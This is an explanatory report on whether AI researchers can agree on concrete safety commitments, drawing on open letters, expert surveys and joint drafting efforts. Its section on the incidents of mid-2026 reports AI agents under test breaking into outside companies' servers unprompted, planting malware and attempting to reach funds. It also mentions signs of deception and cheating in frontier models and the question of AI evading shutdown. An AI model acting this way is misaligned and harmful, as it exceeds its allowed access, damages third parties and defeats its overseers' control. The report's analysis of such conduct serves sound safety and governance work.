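# Can AI researchers agree on concrete safety commitments, and what form could they take?

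## What a shared commitment is and who would have to agree to it

AI researchers regularly issue joint statements about the dangers of AI, usually as open letters. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries asked organisations to keep AI models with hacking skills off the internet by default (dpa-AFX, *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*). Thousands of researchers have signed such warnings and requests. Joint promises about their own work, such as a 2018 pledge to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, are much rarer, even though researchers need nobody else's permission to make them.

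Competition explains some of this, but only the missing promises to slow down. The July signatories wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. A promise to report accidents, or to run risky tests on a disconnected machine, would give rivals much less of an advantage, yet researchers have rarely made those promises together either.

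### Three kinds of joint text

It helps to take one danger, AI systems that can break into computers without human help, and to invent three sentences about it.

A statement of concern is a joint text whose signatories say that a risk is serious, without naming anything that anyone must do. For example, they might write, "AI systems that can hack on their own are a grave danger to the public."

Signatories make a demand on others when they ask someone else to act, usually a government or a company. For example, they might write, "Governments should make companies test such systems offline."

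In a self-binding commitment, the signatories promise to do something themselves, or to refrain from it. "We will test such systems only offline."

These labels tell you who carries the burden. They don't tell you how concrete the text is, and for that five questions are useful:

- Who acts?
- What do they do, or stop doing?
- When does it apply?
- How does anyone check?
- What follows a breach?

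Here is how the invented sentences fare.

| | "...a grave danger to the public" | "Governments should make companies..." | "We will test..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Nobody | Governments, then companies | The signatories |
| What do they do? | Nothing | Pass a rule; test offline | Test offline |
| When does it apply? | No answer | No date | At every test of "such systems", with no start date |
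| How does anyone check? | No answer | No answer, though a government could send inspectors | No answer |
| What follows a breach? | No answer | No answer, though laws usually carry penalties | No answer |

The promise specifies who must do what, but gives outsiders no way to check whether anyone kept it. The demand as written has the same gap, but a government that took it up would probably fill it. A demand can therefore end up with more force than a promise if the government acts, which is far from certain. The words "such systems" also leave a loophole, since somebody has to decide how good at hacking a model must be before the promise covers it.

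A more specific version might read: "From 1 March, each of us will test any model that passes the following hacking exam only on machines without a network connection, will let an outside auditor read the logs, and will withdraw any paper whose tests broke this rule." An outsider could check whether the signatories kept this commitment. But it is about six times as long as the original, and each added clause gives someone another reason not to sign.

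Real texts tend to leave different questions open. In 2025, more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines", AI capabilities or uses that the parties agree must never be reached or allowed. They set a deadline of the end of 2026 and wanted robust enforcement, but they did not say what the lines should be, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out. The White House accord of September 2026 is fairly clear about who does what. The six companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, CNA reported.

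A joint text is "constructive", in the sense useful here, when its signatories propose an action and don't only voice alarm. People often ask AI researchers to be constructive, which can sound like a request for a nicer tone, but tone doesn't matter under this definition. An angry letter qualifies if it proposes a specific testing rule, and a letter that expresses only general worry doesn't, however courteous it is. Many demands on others are constructive in this sense.

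### Who counts as the community

If someone says that "the AI research community" has agreed to the repaired promise above, they could mean any of at least four groups. These groups differ enormously in size and in what their members control.

The broadest group is everyone who writes for the main conferences. NeurIPS (2025), one of the largest meetings in machine learning, counted about 26,382 registrants in 2025, up from 1,354 in 2010. Authors submitted 21,575 papers, and the organisers needed almost 22,000 technical reviewers. The 463 signatories of the October letter would make up less than 2% of registrants even if all of them had registered, and a majority would take over 13,000 signatures. Most of these people don't work on AI risk, and the fact that they haven't signed a letter doesn't show whether they object to it or never saw it.

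Company staff are a smaller group with far more direct control over the most capable systems. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the newsletter writer thezvi cites Andrew Trask's count of staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day: 546 at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind (1.9%). Together that is about 4% of staff. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include lawyers and salespeople, so the share among researchers is likely higher, though these figures don't show by how much. Seniority also matters. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, who have more say over a training run than a junior engineer does. An ordinary employee can promise to refuse certain work but can't promise that the employer won't give it to someone else.

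Academics are in nearly the reverse position. They can usually speak without approval from an employer that sells AI, but few of them could train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), so little would change even if a thousand professors promised not to. A promise about what they will publish, review, teach or test in their own laboratories could change more, because it would limit work they actually do.

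Specialists who study AI's harms fall into two groups. AI safety researchers work mainly on keeping capable systems reliable and under human control, while AI ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability and the effects of AI on the people subject to it. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, with the ethics field centered on two conferences, AIES and FAccT.

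AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't write together much. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Of some 102,000 papers, they identified 6,442, written by 20,690 authors. When they mapped who had written with whom, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the groups.

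However, the same data suggest that a fair number of regular contributors work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as "mixed". Some of this is mechanical, since people who write more have more chances to use a word from the other field's list.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score the content of 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how far each paper engages with the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored low on both as disengagement. Of the remaining 163, they classed 72 as coexistence (the other field's concerns appear, but without real argument), 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation.

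The 95.4% should not be read as hostility, because a paper on how to make image classifiers robust has no particular reason to discuss labour conditions, yet it is still classed as disengaged. The scoring is also less precise than the decimal point suggests. When the two researchers checked a sample by hand, their agreement with the model was moderate at first (0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, a procedure that was unlikely to lower it. Even so, the two fields probably do mostly ignore each other, so a draft commitment circulated through personal contacts will tend to collect signatures from one side.

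Who counts as the community should depend on the act, because the people who have to agree are the ones who could perform it or break the promise. A rule about peer review needs the agreement of conference authors and reviewers, while the staff of a single company hardly matter. A limit on the largest training runs needs the agreement of people at a handful of companies, and no number of academic signatures can substitute for theirs. The revised promise about offline testing needs both groups, plus the safety specialists who run many of the tests.

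Total signature counts are a poor guide to what researchers as a group would accept, for the same reason. The 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, lists religious leaders, authors and cultural figures among the signatories alongside leading AI researchers. That breadth may help with politicians.

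### Where the field divides

Any agreement also has to overcome disagreement about what the danger is. Four positions recur, and many people hold some mixture of them.

Some researchers put the risk of human extinction first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds a strong form of this view. In comments that thezvi reprints, he says experts are split between those who give AI a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and those who say 90% or more, and that officials would close a bridge at once on such odds. He expects ordinary security measures to be futile once AI systems can improve themselves, so he wants to avoid reaching that point at all. Others share his fear but draw a milder conclusion. According to Roytburg and Miller, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad and wants the research on control done beforehand.

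A second group is most concerned about the harms AI already causes, such as biased automated decisions, data collection without consent, and the treatment of the workers who label the data. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is probably the group's best-known member. Its members argue that talk of future catastrophe obscures these harms and draws money and attention away from the people suffering them. Some also doubt fears about losing control of AI, because those fears assume that the systems work better than many of them do. Those on the engineering side usually reply that a call for justice or inclusion is hard to turn into something a developer can build.

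Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named a third position when they described AI as a "normal technology". They argue that inventions may come fast, but firms and institutions take decades to reorganise around them, as they did with electricity, which leaves time to adapt with familiar tools. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, holds a related view on rogue AI systems. He has argued that the security incidents of 2026 mainly reflect engineering failures, CNA reported. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, he didn't sign the October letter.

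The fourth position is that faster development does more good, because every year of delay postpones whatever AI can do for medicine and prosperity. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told CBS that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else", according to Al-Ahed News' *Trump, US Tech Giants Sign Pact to Stop AI from Going Rogue*. He added that companies should never ship unsafe products, and he signed the White House accord. Nvidia was also one of 235 companies behind a July letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, sees the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits.

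Holding one of these positions doesn't determine what a person will sign. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed "Pacing the Frontier." They then assured their accelerationist followers, who want AI as soon as possible, that they still shared the goal of ending death and disease and would fight a permanent pause.

### The incidents of mid-2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had instructed them to. Three other companies then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during tests, Meta said one of its models had reached the internet on its own and hacked a company, and Google said its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of its cyber skills (Karadeglija, 2026, *More damaging AI hacking incidents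 to come unless changes are made*). In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the test environments had inadvertently given the models access to real systems (Insurance Journal, 2026, *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*). One of the models planted malware in a software repository and made an unauthorised attempt to get at funds, though the damage from the July incidents appears to have been limited (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*). "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, while the Hugging Face attack was in the news, but does not mention it. Two days later the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked the US administration to investigate the attack. In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged action on cyber defence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action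 as AI models improve*). The scientists who signed the letter of 13 October blamed some of the break-ins on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*).

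## Surveys of which safety practices AI researchers support

Surveys suggest that AI researchers usually disagree less about what to do than about how dangerous AI is, at least when the questions are general. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want companies to test a model before releasing it. The big exception is whether to slow AI development down.

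### Agreement about research, disagreement about risk

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers every few years since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading venues, such as NeurIPS. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

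The best-known question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, quoted that wording and put the same question to 241 language models. AI researchers' average answer was 18.3% and their median was 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

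They were much closer together on a practical question: 72% wanted more, or much more, research on AI safety.

Nine in ten of the researchers invited didn't answer, which casts much more doubt on the risk estimates than on the support for safety research. If only half of all those invited wanted more safety research, they would have to be about 2.6 times as likely to reply as everyone else to produce the 72% figure. That is possible, but it would be a very large effect for a survey titled "Expert Survey on Progress in AI", which doesn't mention danger. Most respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but if those researchers were just 5% more likely to reply than the others, their true share would be slightly under half.

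AI Impacts reports that the previous round, in October 2023, had a somewhat better response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that round, compared respondents with non-respondents and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether worried people were more likely to reply, since nobody knows the non-respondents' opinions.

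Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because their employers publish less and less in the six venues. That is a serious gap if the aim is a commitment those staff would have to carry out, and interviews fill it only slightly. The nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of three such companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. But according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

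Wording can also change answers substantially. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The answers are 56 years apart, though the two events sound nearly the same. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group asks about several topics in more than one way for this reason.

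Survey answers also depend on whether respondents are given a list of options. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can take a 10% risk seriously and still have a different main concern. When AI Impacts listed scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. A joint statement on deepfakes would therefore start with much broader support than one on rogue AI, even among researchers who rate the chance of catastrophe fairly high.

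*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller survey, shows in more detail how disagreement about risk fits with agreement about safety work. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, again about 10%. Most of the recipients were NeurIPS authors, but Field also emailed doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. The participants rated nine statements, which Field had distilled from objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews.

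Of those who answered, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17% agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". However, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 42% that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people rated all the statements, at least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them. These views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to warrant concern.

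The averages for each profession show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers scored 1.57 on the claim that the risks are overstated, while academics (3.27) and industry staff (3.57) leaned towards agreeing. All three groups leaned towards agreeing that researchers should be concerned, scoring 4.71, 3.95 and 3.71 respectively.

These group figures come from very few people. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so the group probably had seven members. If so, Field's invitations to safety fellows can't explain the headline result of 77%, which would fall only to about 75% without those seven. A more likely source of bias, which Field acknowledges, is that people interested in the subject were more willing to respond.

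The wording is also a problem, because a researcher can "be concerned" without changing anything about their work. The statement about wasted time combines two claims, so people who think safety work slows progress but is worth it have good reason to disagree. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how many think safety work slows progress.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Participants who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation) were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. A short reading in the middle of the survey changed participants' answers very little.

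### Fifty practices for AI laboratories

"More safety research" does not specify what anyone should do. The most detailed evidence here on specific practices comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023), which reports a survey of experts on 50 of them. The survey ran in late April and early May 2023, when far weaker models were in use, so the results record opinion at that time rather than today.

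Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 people they had chosen for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, and 51 (55.4%) responded. Respondents could name more than one sector, and the comparison between sectors used responses from 25 people at AGI labs, 13 academics and 13 people at nonprofits and think tanks. "AGI labs" meant companies like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, plus Microsoft and Meta.

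Each item took the form "AGI labs should...", and respondents rated it from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average across all 50 was 1.39, and just 4.5% of the 2,285 individual ratings expressed any disagreement. Seven practices won agreement from 98% of those who rated them:

- assessing risks before deployment
- evaluating models for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits of models
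- restricting how people can use a powerful model
- red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave
- monitoring how people use deployed systems
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

Few respondents opposed even the most disputed practices. The highest level of disagreement was over whether labs should avoid "capabilities jumps", meaning the deployment of a model much more capable than any existing one. Six people disagreed, or 16.2% of those who answered this optional item. Six (15.4%) objected to letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise a model before deployment, and seven (13.7%) objected to a rule against open-sourcing powerful models unless the lab can show that doing so is safe enough. The only practice without majority support was notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, which about 42% favoured. Most of the other respondents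 to that item were neutral or didn't know.

On the whole, lab staff weren't the ones objecting to the items with less support. Competition therefore probably doesn't explain the weaker support, even though these items would make a lab show its work to rivals or hold back its best product.

| Average rating (−2 to 2) | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
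| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Lab staff were more supportive than outsiders of scrutiny by competitors and of avoiding capability jumps (0.9 against 0.4 for the latter). They were less supportive of telling governments about upcoming releases and of pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though they still supported pausing (1.4 against 1.9). None of these differences on single items was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence at best. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons. People outside the labs may have worried about companies colluding, or may have thought that the idea wouldn't work.

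Some kinds of openness are compatible with labs' competing interests. No respondent disagreed that labs should share information about security threats and incidents with each other, and reporting accidents to governments and other labs scored 1.7.

The survey is fairly good evidence of what specialists in AGI safety and governance thought, because the 92 people invited made up a large part of what was then a small field.

 

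The result is weaker evidence of what researchers outside that field think. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably favoured people they already knew, and the lab respondents who agreed to be named include Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, who work on safety at Google DeepMind. An engineer whose job is to make models faster might have answered differently. Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, rated the paper highly, but *Unjournal Evaluation of Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety* lists sampling bias among their concerns, along with the gap between agreeing with a practice in the abstract and putting it into effect.

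The items were abstract. For example, one was "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." This specifies who acts and what they do, but it doesn't define "sufficiently dangerous" and includes no way to check compliance and no penalty for breaking it. Two people could both strongly agree with it and still disagree about whether any particular model calls for a pause. Schuett and colleagues say the abstract framing probably raised agreement, but they defend it by arguing that others can work out the details of a practice once it has broad support.

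The break-ins of July 2026 show how much can depend on those details. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests for dangerous capabilities, and such testing was one of the two most popular practices in 2023. Respondents also supported containing dangerous models, for instance by cutting them off from networks, but this ranked only 33rd of the 50 practices, with a score of 1.3. A text limited to the most popular practices would have required the tests without specifying where to run them.

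### Whether to slow down

Researchers do not agree, however, on the overall speed of AI development. AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In the 2024 survey, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, Portfolio reports. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

By comparison, 72% wanted more safety research. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% of all respondents wanted more safety research without choosing a slower pace, which is more than half of those who wanted the research. It is therefore a misreading to cite the 72% as support for a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work).

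Field also asked when "we should build AGI", with options from never to as fast as possible, and found a similar spread. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", and industry staff were more divided.

Opinion may have shifted since then, but the newer evidence is limited. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% said that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, random error alone could move that figure by nine or ten points either way, so it doesn't establish any change from the 34% figure from 2024. The questions also differ, since Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems and the earlier question was about the global pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving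 systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure may come from the same survey, combining those who want to slow down with those who want to stop.

The Cybernews respondents also had mixed expectations. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

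A pause that depends on a warning sign seems easier to accept than a general slowdown. In the Schuett survey, the item on pausing when dangerous capabilities appear scored 1.6, well above the item on increasing computing power only gradually (1.2). Someone who expects AI to remain harmless can readily accept a conditional pause because they don't expect the condition to be met. Agreeing to one may therefore only postpone the main disagreement until somebody has to decide whether dangerous capabilities have appeared.

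### From survey answers to a signed text

Researchers can turn the agreement found in surveys into a written text. In October 2023, about five months after the Schuett survey closed, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others released a policy paper. *Science* published it in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The published version has 25 authors, including people from computer science, law, economics and history.

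Many of their proposals resemble items that scored well in the survey. They wanted regulators to have models evaluated for dangerous capabilities before deployment (2nd of the 50 items by average score) and to require incident reports (10th). They wanted governments to be ready to pause development in response to worrying capabilities (16th) and to demand security that could withstand state-backed hackers (25th). They also asked companies to make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a specified capability appears.

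The match isn't perfect, since the paper also called for registration, and the nearest item in the survey, registering large training runs with a state body, came 43rd. The two sources also aren't independent, because Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield both co-wrote the paper and are listed as respondents to the survey.

The paper was more precise than the survey in places. The survey item called for "a significant fraction" of lab employees to work on safety, while the paper called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. An auditor could check spending against the paper's figure, once someone had settled which projects count as safety, but could not check "a significant fraction." However, only 25 people signed the paper, and they mostly made demands of others and no promises about their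 own research.

The White House accord of September 2026, which six companies signed, provides for outside assessments and a board committee. These provisions resemble two practices that experts in the survey had endorsed in the abstract, third-party audits (1.8) and board risk committees (1.4), though there is no evidence that the survey led to the accord. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues could find no public sign that any of the labs had a board risk committee.

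### "Labs should" and "I will"

Respondents who agreed that a lab should do something didn't promise to do it, or even to argue for it at work. Academics and people at nonprofits could endorse an audit of OpenAI without any effect on their own work, yet they were less enthusiastic than lab staff. Across all 50 items, academics averaged 1.16 and civil society 1.36, against 1.54 for lab staff, so being unaffected by the practices doesn't fully explain the high scores. But lab staff answered anonymously and as individuals, and their answers didn't oblige them to put any practice into effect. Of the 51 respondents, 18 didn't give permission to be listed even as participants, and being listed is a much smaller step than signing a pledge.

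Experts in another survey also looked to companies and governments. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 and judged who should deal with them. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That is sensible, since these groups have the most power over the systems, but it leads much more readily to demands on others than to commitments that bind the experts themselves.

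To find out what researchers would commit to, a survey would need to ask what they would do themselves and what they would give up to do it. For example, "AGI labs should report accidents and near misses" could become "I will report any accident in my own experiments to a public database within thirty days, even if it delays my paper." Support would probably fall, but answers to the original item don't show by how much.

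Schuett and colleagues also held a workshop while the survey was open, where 21 of the invited experts discussed obstacles to shared practices. Some obstacles were intellectual, such as the lack of agreed definitions and of good criteria for audits. Others, such as competition between the labs, would remain even if everyone agreed on the wording. Cooperating to ease that competition could breach antitrust law, and a lab that openly reported a risk might later have the report used against it in court. A researcher could therefore sincerely give incident reporting the top score even if their company's lawyers forbid it.

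## What happens when experts who disagree deliberate or draft together

Survey respondents answer alone and don't have to defend their answers or agree on wording with an opponent. Since 2023, several groups of experts have either debated their disagreements or drafted text together. Even weeks of debate hardly changed anyone's mind about how dangerous AI is, but people with very different views wrote down a fair number of practices they all support.

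### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

A tournament in 2022 showed that specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together on the question that divided them. The institute published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

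The institute recruited two groups, each of 11 people, that disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two specialists. The members of the concerned group were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading threat.

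For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These are the groups' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
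| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Many participants didn't credit the arguments for their change of mind. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

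Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed about what would happen next: how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group had in mind the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

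The thousand-year figures show that the sceptics weren't especially optimistic about AI. The thousand-year question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, including large falls in population or wellbeing, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the dispute seems to be about when things might go badly.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates a lot. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that answering a top question like this would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. It added that nobody should expect much more from a single question, since people who knew of a decisive one would probably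 disagree less already.

I would be a mistake to dismiss the METR question because of that small number.

Both groups cared about the answer, though their other top questions mostly differed. Theoretical arguments mostly didn't persuade the sceptics, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Both groups therefore have a reason to want tests for these capabilities run and published, even though they expect different results. The institute didn't ask them to agree on any practice, so we can only guess whether they would have signed a statement calling for this.

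Later events have supplied some of the evidence the sceptics wanted. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article mentions early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. The break-ins of July 2026 followed, but a break-in is not the same as an AI system copying itself or resisting shutdown, and LeCun blames poor engineering. Demonstrations can evidently leave such disagreements unresolved, and most of the project's questions will not resolve until 2030. The journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), replaced "potential and pitfalls" in the subtitle with "limits".

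The project is also limited as evidence about AI researchers, because nine of the 11 sceptics were forecasters. It shows that specialists and skilled outsiders failed to persuade each other. Two camps of AI researchers might be more or less successful.

### Two rival forecasts and a joint list

Two camps that disagree about AI wrote something together in 2025. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others in one camp published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then transforms the world within years. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor, in the other camp, published "AI as Normal Technology".

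In July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to fail. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was also there, then drafted a joint article from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result, by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, has eleven points. The first five are mostly predictions. The other six contain these practices:

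- Invest in research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), and build other controls that would still work if alignment failed.
- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and give no current system autonomous control over critical things such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors evaluate models during and after training.
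- Protect whistleblowers, and give independent safety researchers a legal safe harbour.
- Build enough expertise in government to track AI and evaluate models.
- Get information about capabilities and safety incidents out of the companies quickly, so that nobody can make very rapid progress in secret.
- Let useful AI products spread through the economy, though not as fast as possible.

The two sides still disagree about nearly everything in the more distant future. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 as their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do as well as the best people can, but faster and cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect it soon. They think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would need to learn from the real world for a long time.

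This affects how the two sides would apply the list. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls other than alignment to help manage AI's effects. The other three expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider alignment essential. They also say in a footnote that it may one day make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems that have passed rigorous checks. The two sides therefore agree about critical systems only for today's AI, and that agreement could lapse when the stakes are higher.

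Kapoor and Narayanan had themselves explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find, but the joint list doesn't depend on one. Someone who fears a sudden jump in capabilities wants outside audits to catch it, and someone who expects slow change can want the same audits to catch ordinary product failures.

As a draft commitment, though, the Asterisk article is incomplete, with no threshold for a "frontier" developer, no definition of a critical system and no penalties. Nearly every item is a demand on companies or governments. The only work the group says it is doing itself is developing measures that could show which of the two forecasts is coming true. None of the eleven points deals with bias, consent to data collection or the treatment of data workers, so although the agreement includes people who disagree about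 how fast AI will change the world, it doesn't address the concerns of researchers who worry mainly about present harms.

### Agreeing on what to study

A much larger group produced the Singapore Consensus, on an easier subject. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, from Chinese and Western universities, and from several governments, all of whom took part as individuals. They included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, and Rumman Chowdhury, best known for her work on algorithmic bias.

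The participants started from a consultation draft. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, had prepared it from existing research agendas, several of them written by AI companies. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending and revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. They describe the final text as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus".

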